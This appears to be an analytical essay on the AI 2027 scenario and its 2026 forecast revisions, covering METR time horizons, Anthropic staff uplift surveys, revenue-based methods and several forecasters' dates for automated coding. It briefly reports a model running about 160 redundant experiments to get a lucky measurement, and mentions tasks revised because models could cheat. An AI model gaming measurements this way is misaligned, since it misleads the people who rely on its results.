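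| Scores counted on SWE-bench Verified | April 2025 | Summer 2025 | Share of the predicted rise to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's grading | 72% | 74.5% | 19% |
| Public leaderboard | 65% | About 75% | 50% |
| Anthropic's results with many attempts | 70.3% | About 80% | 67% |

By the end of September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 82% with many attempts. A commenter objected that these attempts might cost more than paying a person to do the work, and that the program that picks the answers might not work as well on other software. The reviewer answered that the benchmark measures what AI can do, whatever it costs. But cost matters in a scenario about replacing programmers, and SC has to be cheap by definition. Still, the middle and bottom rows compare similar kinds of scores at both dates. The AI Futures Project's 72% matches an early figure that OpenAI announced for o3, well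 above the best entry on the public leaderboard, and starting that high makes the later gain look especially small.

Even the generous scores rose more slowly than the scenario predicted. The commenter calculated that they had risen 12 points in six months, a third slower than the predicted 15 points in five months, and that almost all of the rise had come in the first two months.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), posted on LessWrong in April 2026, took a very different approach. Its author, who works on AI adoption in Hamburg, divided the scenario into 53 predictions and gave each a status. AI agents collect the evidence every week, and the author approves any change:

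| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups add up to 27 predictions, or 51%. This share isn't directly comparable to the AI Futures Project's 65%, which measures speed, though the tracker's author considered the two broadly in line. If half of the predictions had come true exactly on time and the rest were not yet due, the share would be 50% and the speed 100%. Leaving out the 22 predictions that are emerging or not yet testable raises the share to 87%. The count also weights easy and hard predictions equally. The tracker's author used the AI Futures Project's grading as a reference, so the two assessments are not independent.

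In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. The scenario does not have AI that good at hacking until Agent-2, in early 2027. The tracker's author used this as the main example of a pattern in which risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. But finding security flaws is itself a capability, so the example is better described as one capability arriving early while others were late. It suggests that a single multiplier hides differences between skills.

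Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had given the latest dates for SC in April 2025, also reviewed the scenario that month. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares the scenario's events with real ones instead of comparing scores. In the scenario, the Department of Defense begins contracting directly with OpenBrain in late 2026, while in reality Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The scenario also has OpenBrain keep Agent-2 from the public in January 2027, and Anthropic actually limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations in April 2026.

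Other parallels are looser. In the story, the government distrusts individual employees who sympathize with AI safety, whereas in February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic as a whole a supply chain risk after the company refused some of its terms. A federal judge later blocked the decision. FutureSearch also noted that China, which has a major part in the scenario, had done little that resembled its role there.

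People who look for parallels tend to find them, and FutureSearch acknowledged that it could not measure how many details of the story were right. Its forecasters had thought the scenario farfetched a year earlier and now found many of its predictions "scarily close" to reality. They moved their median for SC only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031, because they still expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and friction with governments to slow progress.

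## The April 2026 update and why the forecasts moved earlier

In April 2026, after a year of moving its forecasts later, the AI Futures Project moved them earlier. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder (AC) went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project reminded readers that it had promised to update "in both directions".

| Median | Kokotajlo, before | Kokotajlo, April | Lifland, before | Lifland, April |
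|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| TED-AI | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | January 2035 | About mid-2033 |

The team said its TED-AI medians had moved about a year and a half earlier, which gives the April dates in the bottom row. Those dates were still later than 2028 and 2031, the years the two forecasters had given when the scenario came out.

The team changed two important inputs to its model. Both forecasters shortened their estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three working years to one, while Lifland kept his at 125 years. The team also listed a new set of METR tasks and results for three new models as causes, but these mattered mainly as reasons for the shorter doubling time.

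### METR's new set of tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released on January 29, expanded the task suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, a model could cheat or the scoring contained errors. It also moved the tests from its own software to Inspect, a framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute, but this move made little difference to the results.

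The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the error bars for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the rest.

The new suite also changed the trend:

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
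|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old results for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower estimates for the older models and higher ones for the newer models made the trend steeper.

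The old trend since 2023 doubles about every 5.4 months and the new one about every 4.3 months. The forecasters' previous estimate of 5.5 months was close to the old trend, and their new estimates lie on either side of the new one. Changing the tasks could therefore account for most of the revision, even without any new models. METR considers the new task suite an improvement, but thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. A steeper line through mostly the same models is weaker evidence of faster progress than a series of unexpectedly good new models would be.

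*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis on LessWrong, also estimated 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. That interval includes both new estimates but not the old one. However, it is too narrow because the analysis treats human completion times as exact.

The recent pace of growth in METR time horizons may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) estimated it at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing power. Kokotajlo had made the same argument in December. Lifland's figure was half a month longer than Kokotajlo's, and he thought this was because he gave more weight to a partial return to the older trend.

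### The measurement of Claude Opus 4.6

METR added Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to its published results in February. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, compared with 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes.

The 80% result was less remarkable. Todd observed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% but on it or just below it at 80%. The AI Futures Project sets its requirement for AC at 80%, so for its purposes Opus 4.6 showed the fast trend continuing rather than speeding up.

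The 12-hour figure is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there is little data on where Opus 4.6's success rate falls off. METR described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique on LessWrong, objected to the wide intervals and the shortage of long tasks. In response, a METR researcher agreed that the shortage was a real problem and that METR could not accurately measure Opus 4.6's 50% horizon.

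METR had already corrected the figure once. Until March 3, its method penalized steep curves, which made the fitted curves too flat and inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then tested how much other reasonable choices would change the result. The table gives the main ones, with some values worked out from METR's percentage changes:

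| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours | Over 2 hours |
| Same steepness for every model's curve | About 8 hours 20 minutes | About 95 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | About 50 minutes |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 76 minutes |

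The second row shows the effect of occasional failures on very easy tasks. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on those tasks, so a few failures flatten the whole curve. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

The result for private tasks differs because Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5 on RE-Bench, whose tasks are public. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR suspected that the difference arose because a handful of tasks can greatly affect the result.

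The last row allows for errors in the estimated task lengths. METR calculated that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true value. The longest estimates on such a list are probably too high, which inflates the horizons of the models that can do those tasks.

These uncertainties affect the forecast less than the confidence interval suggests. The 80% figures in the table range from about 50 minutes to somewhat over two hours, a difference of about 1.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, that moves the date by about five months. The error could be larger. The LessWrong reanalysis found METR's 80% horizons to be too high by roughly a factor of ten, which METR researchers disputed, but even an error of that size would move the date by only about a year. The uncertainty matters more for the doubling time, because an imprecise result for the newest model makes it hard to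 tell whether the trend is changing.

### How much each change contributed

If the 80% horizon starts at 70 minutes in February 2026 and keeps doubling at a constant rate, it will reach one working year (2,000 hours, or 120,000 minutes) after log₂(120,000/70), or about 10.7, doublings. Reaching three working years takes about 12.3 doublings.

| 80% horizon needed for AC | At 5.5 months per doubling | At 4 months per doubling |
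|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | 68 months (October 2031) | 49 months (March 2030) |
| 1 working year | 59 months (January 2031) | 43 months (September 2029) |

Together, Kokotajlo's two changes bring the date forward by 25 months. The shorter doubling time accounts for 16 to 19 of those months and the lower requirement for the other 6 to 9, depending on which change is applied first.

Lifland changed only the doubling time, which he shortened by a month. His 125-year requirement is 17.7 doublings away, so this saves about 18 months, which is about how far his median for AC moved.

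The higher starting point contributed little to the earlier forecasts. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025. If that had doubled every 5.5 months, it would have reached about 55 minutes by February. The actual figure was 70 minutes, which is a third of a doubling higher, or less than two months of progress at that rate. Some of the difference may come from METR's change of tasks.

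### Why the full model gives earlier dates

If horizons doubled at a constant rate, Kokotajlo's new settings would put AC in September 2029, over a year later than his median. The AI Futures Model gives an earlier date because doublings get easier as horizons get longer, and because AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Slower growth in computing power and staff pushes the date later, as the AI Futures Project explained in December, but with Kokotajlo's settings AC arrives before that slowdown has much effect.

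Lifland showed how the model responds to individual settings in a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog. He started with Kokotajlo's median values and replaced two of them with his own:

| Settings | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | June 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's, with a doubling time of 4.5 months | October 2028 |
| The same, with a requirement of 125 years instead of 1 | December 2029 |
| Lifland's | November 2029 |

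Those two inputs explain almost all of the difference between the forecasters' model runs. Lifland's stated median was later still, at mid-2030, and he attributed the rest of the disagreement mostly to intuition. Kokotajlo felt that extending the recent progress of coding agents led to AC in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland thought it would likely take longer.

The table also shows how much acceleration the model assumes. Going from one year to 125 years takes seven doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, these would take 31 months, but in the model they take only 14 months. Kokotajlo's change from three years to one is 1.6 doublings, so it probably moved his date by only three to seven months. The change in doubling time probably moved it by about a year, since Lifland found a four-month shift from a change a third as large. Together, the two shifts roughly match the year and a half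 by which his median moved.

METR's data do not show whether this acceleration is real. The LessWrong reanalysis found that an exponential curve and an accelerating one fitted the results equally well, but the 50% horizon reaches 125 years in July 2032 on the exponential curve and in December 2029 on the accelerating one. The evidence behind the April update therefore supports a faster current pace, but the assumption that makes the full model's dates so early still depends on the arguments that titotal and others had disputed.

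The TED-AI forecast moved about as much as the AC forecast, although the new measurements were almost entirely about coding and related technical work. In the model, the gap between the two milestones depends mainly on how quickly AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo used a value of 3.0 for this, and Lifland used 2.1. Using Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's simulation increases the time between AC and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

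AI time horizons can be much shorter outside coding. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require an AI to operate a computer visually. One reader asked the team whether it really saw a roughly 50% chance that by July 2029 AI could design a complex machine with hundreds of parts as well as an expert mechanical engineer. The team said it did. None of the April evidence tested that kind of skill, so the TED-AI dates depend much more on the model than the AC dates do.

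### Revenue, the grading and company researchers

The AI Futures Project also cited evidence from outside the model. By early February, nine months after its release, Claude Code had passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue, about five times its September level. Anthropic's total revenue was still growing tenfold a year and was above $10 billion.

This is good evidence that coding agents had become more useful, because customers were paying for them. The implications for AI as a whole are less clear. Todd calculated that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year, and that the industry's growth was speeding up because faster-growing Anthropic made up more of the total. Anthropic can't gain market share indefinitely. The AI Futures Project had similar doubts, because extending the trends to the end of 2026 would put annual revenue at $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion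 for OpenAI, and the team found it hard to imagine Anthropic so far ahead with less computing power.

The team's other evidence was its February grading. If events continue at 65% of the scenario's pace, AC arrives in 2028, which fits Kokotajlo's new median. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two methods share authors and both use METR's time horizons, and the grading's adjusted date of mid-2028 came partly from the AI Futures Model.

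Finally, some researchers at AI companies whom the team respects were still saying, publicly and privately, that they expected AI to automate AI research soon, and earlier than the team did. The AI Futures Project gave their views a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at these companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then. It gave them only a little because many other researchers expect AC later.

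Company forecasts have also been too early. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave this forecast about a 6% chance, based on his own reading of what it required. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025, which, as far as Greenblatt could tell, had not happened.

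### Cotra's revision

Ajeya Cotra, who had compared AI with the human brain in a 2020 report and now worked at METR, also reacted to the same models. On January 14 she had predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. On March 5 she wrote that this already looked much too low and raised her estimate to over 100 hours.

Cotra was more impressed by Opus 4.6's results on individual tasks than by its 12-hour figure, which she did not take literally. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Getting from 12 to 100 hours by the end of the year requires a doubling about every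 three and a half months, faster than either of the AI Futures Project's new estimates.

She also doubted that the measure would still make sense at that length. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project can be divided into parts, and a project that takes years should nearly always be divisible. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could work on projects of almost any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. Measured time horizons would then rise faster than exponentially.

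Cotra thought this probably would not work completely, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might itself take two months. A commenter on Todd's essay had become more skeptical of superexponential growth for a related reason. Being able to finish tasks that take several weeks does not make a junior programmer as good as a senior one at planning and guiding the development of a million lines of code.

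On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra stayed at a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026. Other forecasters had told her in January that this seemed a bit high, but she now thought it was about right. She still considered full automation much more likely over the next three to five years, because it requires judgment and creativity as well as coding. But she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled it out for 2026.

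### Greenblatt's easily checked tasks

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He had been at about 25% at the start of 2025 but moved his forecast later after GPT-5.

His main new observation was that AI's performance depended far more than he had expected on whether it could check its own work. For some software tasks, an AI can write a set of tests and then revise the program until it passes. Individual mistakes do little harm because the tests reveal them. Companies can also train models on such tasks more easily, since the tests supply a score.

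Greenblatt estimated that AI's 50% time horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap to check and need no new ideas than on METR's suite. He had previously expected a factor of four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was two to three times shorter than METR's. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, these ratios give very different answers:

| Kind of task | Approximate 50% horizon |
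|---|---|
| Random tasks inside AI companies | 4 to 6 hours |
| METR's suite | 12 hours |
| Easily checked, with no new ideas needed | 240 hours, or nearly a month and a half of work |

His own direct estimate for the last kind was higher, between a month and several years. It came partly from experiments in which he built software to coordinate many AI agents and gave them large projects. Two were easily checked software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. After an hour or two of his instructions, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on these two projects, though the code was low quality.

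He also gave the agents a hard AI research problem whose results were easy to check. They made only as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They weren't good at finding ideas or deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. They also used computing power inefficiently.

This contrast limits what the software results imply about automating research. Most AI research needs expensive experiments, or judgment about what to try and how to read the results. Greenblatt thought AI's judgment was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. He still moved his forecast earlier, partly because he thought growth on easily checked tasks had become superexponential sooner than he expected. If he is right, this is the first real example of the acceleration that the AI Futures Model assumes, but it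 occurred on the tasks where mistakes are easiest to correct.

He initially placed his forecasts between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's in a comment on the AI Futures Project's update. On reflection, he found that they were close to Lifland's, with a slightly earlier date for AC and a later one for TED-AI. His median date for when a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020 was early 2031, about a year later than Cotra's.

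### Lowering the requirement because one model impressed

The AI Futures Project said Kokotajlo had cut his requirement for AC from three years to one "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". This reason seems strange at first, because the requirement describes how difficult a company's coding work is, and a new model doesn't make that work easier.

The change has a reasonable argument behind it. If a model with an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes is already more useful to programmers than Kokotajlo expected, then full automation may require a shorter horizon than he had thought. Kwa had previously objected that three years was far too long. But Opus 4.6 had already affected the forecast through the doubling time and the starting point, so lowering the requirement as well risks counting the same good result more than once. Kokotajlo agreed with a reader who suggested that the forecasts seemed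 fairly sensitive to how impressive new models are.

Compared with Kokotajlo, Lifland thought AC would require greater reliability and involve longer tasks. They also disagreed about how to count time on work that many people do in parallel. Kokotajlo also argued that an AI does not need to be able to manage the longest projects at the outset, as long as it improves quickly enough to be ready for each one when it comes up. Lifland said he didn't fully understand this argument.

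The definition of the AC milestone adds to the difficulty. A reader pointed out that no company will ever have to choose between firing its programmers and giving up AI, so two forecasters could look at the same company and disagree about whether it had reached AC. Lifland acknowledged the weakness but said the alternatives the team had considered all seemed worse.

Lowering the requirement probably moved Kokotajlo's date by only a few months, so the April revision does not depend on it. But the choice between one year and 125 years moved the model's date by more than a year, and nobody had a measurement that could settle it. By August, the team counted this among the "huge weaknesses" of using time horizons (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo had already said in April that he thought a solid trend in how much AI speeds up programmers' work would be significantly better evidence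 than METR's.

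## The August 2026 update: new methods and a second grading

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published on August 16, adds two ways of estimating when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, one from coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers) and one from AI companies' revenue. It keeps the time-horizon method as a third. The AI Futures Project based its forecast mainly on an estimate of the trend in coding uplift, a trend Kokotajlo had called for in April. His median for AC moved from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's from mid-2030 to January 2030. The team also graded the AI 2027 scenario again and estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of its pace.

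### Why time horizons were no longer enough

The AI Futures Project looked beyond time horizons because, as critics had already pointed out, the horizon needed for AC was unknown and the shape of the trend was disputed.

METR was also running out of tasks that were hard enough. It estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, had a 50% horizon of "at least" 16 hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, that was the upper end of what METR could measure. Forecasters can't calculate a doubling time from a series whose latest point is only a lower bound.

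The team preferred coding uplift to time horizon because it was much less uncertain about the level of uplift that corresponds to AC. It also expects uplift to accelerate somewhat, but the predicted AC date depends less on that assumption. However, uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon.

### The three-parameter uplift model

An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the model tracks the amount above 1 and assumes that it grows exponentially. If u is today's coding uplift, U is the uplift at AC, and D is the doubling time of (uplift − 1), then

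months until AC = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x for today's uplift, 5 months for the doubling time and 20x for the uplift at AC. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, and AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
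|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 1.04x today | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift is 1.2x today | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is 4x today | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 4.2 | 30 | February 2029 |
| AC requires 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

If uplift today is only 1.2x, the amount above 1 is a fifth of what Kokotajlo assumed, but AC arrives just a year later, because each halving of that amount adds one more doubling, or five months. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion.

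The 20x figure is partly a judgment. The full AI Futures Model gives an uplift of 32x at AC in the median case. The team lowered this to 20x because the model leaves out the possibility of using AI to do coding tasks less efficiently than people would.

A reader of the post questioned whether any speedup can show that AI can work alone. Suppose AI instantly does 95% of the coding that used to fill programmers' time, and people still have to do the remaining 5%. The programmers would be 20 times as fast, but nothing would get finished without them. Such a company would much rather give up AI than its programmers, so it would be far from AC. The reader therefore thought that evidence of AI working independently should count for much more than evidence of speedups.

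The full model deals with this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%, so the share reaches 100% at a finite level of capability. The team considers it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important coding tasks. The team's view is plausible in the long run, but it leaves open how long the last few percent will take, and today's uplift is little help in estimating that.

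In the full model, a forecaster enters today's uplift, its doubling time, and an assumption about how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty. The model then calculates the capability level at which AI can do all of these tasks. A forecaster using time horizons or revenue instead sets that level from the outside trend. In the full model, uplift grows almost exponentially while AC is far away, then faster as AC approaches. The model also accounts for AI speeding up the research and for changes over time in the growth of computing power and staff.

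### Anthropic's staff surveys

The main evidence for the doubling time comes from Anthropic, which has asked some of its staff how much new Claude models help them:

| Model | Date | Respondents | Reported productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 7 researchers, 6 of whom gave a number | Median 1.25x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 18 technical staff | Median 2x, mean 3.2x |
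| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 staff | Mean 2.5x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Technical staff | Geometric mean about 4x |

The AI Futures Project used the first and last rows. Going from 1.25x to 4x raises the amount above 1 from 0.25 to 3. That is a 12-fold increase, or about 3.6 doublings. Over seven months, this comes to one doubling about every two months.

The team considered this too fast because Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The team estimated when Anthropic's long-run trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level and used that date instead of the actual one. This lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months, which implies that Mythos Preview was roughly five and a half months early. Kokotajlo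 then chose a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought growth was slower.

The 1.25x starting point is very weak. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists the six estimates behind it as gains of 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%, and 1.25x is the median. Using the geometric mean, the statistic Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, would give 1.35x, and the rise to 4x would then take 3.1 doublings instead of 3.6.

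The respondents also changed from survey to survey. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited mainly from the 30 staff members who used Claude Code most. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project attributes this selection to the Sonnet 4.5 survey, apparently by mistake. The mean gain fell from 3.2x for Opus 4.5 to 2.5x for Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 was the better model. Differences between groups of 16 or 18 people can evidently affect the results more than differences between models.

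The surveys also asked about productivity in general, but the model requires the speedup in coding, which is normally larger. If the answers were accurate, they would therefore imply an even larger coding speedup.

They probably are not. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, according to Anthropic. But The Decoder reported that the company believes the true gain is somewhat smaller and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

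The AI Futures Project responds that a steady bias would not affect the doubling time. If staff always reported three times their real gain (the amount above 1x), the reported 1.25x and 4x would correspond to true values of about 1.08x and 2x, and the gain would still have grown twelvefold. The trend would be misleading only if the bias had grown a lot.

This works if people exaggerate the gain by a constant factor, but METR's first trial suggests another pattern. Its developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, a speedup of 1.25x, when it had slowed them to 0.84x. If Anthropic's researchers were off by the same ratio, their true uplift was 0.84x in September 2025 and about 2.7x in April 2026. The amount above 1 would have started out negative, so it would have no doubling time. Anthropic's staff may well judge their speed better than METR's developers did, but in the first survey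 they gave the same figure as those developers, whom AI was slowing down.

### What a fourfold speedup would mean

Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that Mythos Preview had made Anthropic four times as productive in the strongest sense. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he distinguished several meanings of the claim. One is that Anthropic would be as well off if its staff had no AI but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Another is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. The second is much easier to achieve, because people with AI take on low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

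Using the stronger meaning, he guessed that the speedup was about 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering. If he came to believe in a 4x speedup, his median for AC would move from four years away to about 1.3 years, mainly because such a speedup would show that AI was already closer to full automation than he had thought. He later gave the AI Futures Project a private estimate of 1.7x for all research labor, which Kokotajlo considered when choosing 2x for coding.

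Anthropic estimated that the 4x uplift its staff reported made overall progress less than twice as fast, because new ideas need testing on a lot of computing power. It said that doubling the pace would take an uplift of around 40x, about ten times what its staff reported. Greenblatt calculated that about 5x would be enough, by raising the labor speedup to the power of 0.55 and assuming that algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress. He reads the AI Futures Model as implying about 8x. Nobody has published the calculation behind Anthropic's figure, and the gap between these estimates is large enough to matter more for takeoff than any of the survey's sampling problems.

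Anthropic's other evidence about Mythos Preview supports the distinction one reader drew between speed and independence. In a separate survey, only one of 18 staff members thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. The staff mentioned weak judgment, poor checking of its own work and trouble managing vague, week-long tasks. On one optimization problem, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic also looked into several early reports of major research contributions by the model and found that the contributions were smaller than first reported.

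METR had criticized Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 before the August forecast. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) mostly concerned a different question in the survey, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer option was a probability below 50%, which covers anything from "impossible" to "nearly even odds". Anthropic told staff in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and followed up with five people whose answers suggested higher risk. According to METR, Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no".

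Those flaws would tend to make a model look less capable, so they are not a reason to think that 4x is too high. METR's more general objection applies to both questions. Its experience with trials made it doubt that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

### METR's evidence on uplift

Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04x comes from METR's second study of open-source developers. Expressed as speedups, its results were 1.04x for the new recruits (confidence interval 0.92x to 1.18x) and 1.22x for the returning developers (0.92x to 1.61x).

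Details from the study show why METR considered these estimates too low. One developer admitted to holding back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was running, also struggled to say how long a task had taken.

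The study is also out of date, since it began in August 2025. If uplift was 1.2x in November 2025 and the amount above 1x has doubled every five months since, uplift would have reached about 1.7x by August 2026. The 1.2x row in the table above is therefore pessimistic even for someone who fully trusts the study.

A broader survey by METR (2026) suggests slower growth than Anthropic's. Technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. By these estimates, the amount above 1 had a doubling time of about seven months in the first year and would have one of about 20 months in the second. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a seven-month doubling time delays AC to early 2029, and a 20-month one delays it to 2033.

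The value of someone's work is different from their coding speed, and people who overestimate their present gains may also be bad at predicting future ones. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group surveyed, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. But the same people answered the same question about all three dates, so this series is more consistent than Anthropic's.

Records of merged code don't depend on self-assessment. Anthropic merged 2.5 times as much code per contributor in the last quarter of 2025 as it had in 2021–2024. That rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The increase over the 2021–2024 level therefore grew from 1.5 times that level to 4.8 and then 7, with a doubling time of less than two months at first and then about five and a half months. The more recent rate is close to Kokotajlo's estimate. But Anthropic says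 8x overstates the productivity gain, and Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with the conclusions he had drawn from it.

### The revenue method

The second new method starts with an exponential curve that the team fitted to the leading AI developer's annualized revenue as a function of its models' ECI score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. In August 2026 the leading score was 161 and was rising by 15 points a year, so the curve implied tenfold revenue growth a year.

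The forecaster then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first reached AC. In April, the AI Futures Project had suggested one possible sign, that income from AI coding would soon exceed the combined pay of all software engineers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader earns $50 billion a year and AC corresponds to $1 trillion, so revenue must grow 20-fold. That would take about 16 months at tenfold growth a year, 20 months at sixfold and 33 months at threefold. The team did not expect tenfold growth to last, and its median estimates for the current rate were between fivefold and sevenfold.

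Because the forecast bases revenue on the capability score instead of the date, it changes when AI progress speeds up or slows down. If fewer new datacenters slow the growth of ECI from 15 points a year to 10, the same increase in revenue takes one and a half times as long. If AI speeds up research, the increase takes less time.

Revenue is easy to measure but only loosely related to AC. A company can earn more without improving its models by serving customers with a larger share of its chips or by charging higher margins. The team acknowledged that its curve omits changes in chip share and margins, and that revenue might not grow exponentially with capability even if both stayed fixed. Competition can also push prices down as models get better. Revenue comes from everything AI does for customers, so it could pass any chosen threshold while AI still needed human programmers.

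### How much the agreement between methods is worth

The update's three authors all gave uplift the most weight. The three methods produced quite similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident, since he had chosen the inputs without working out the results in his head.

The agreement among the three methods is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be. Each method sets how much effective compute AC requires, and the same model then simulates how quickly companies reach that amount. An error in the model's assumptions about chips or research would affect all three dates. The same people also chose the uncertain inputs, including the time horizon, uplift and revenue that correspond to AC. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. They tried to choose the inputs before looking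 at results, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift values.

### The new forecasts

Brendan Halstead joined Kokotajlo and Lifland as a forecaster for this update. Their all-things-considered forecasts for AC were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
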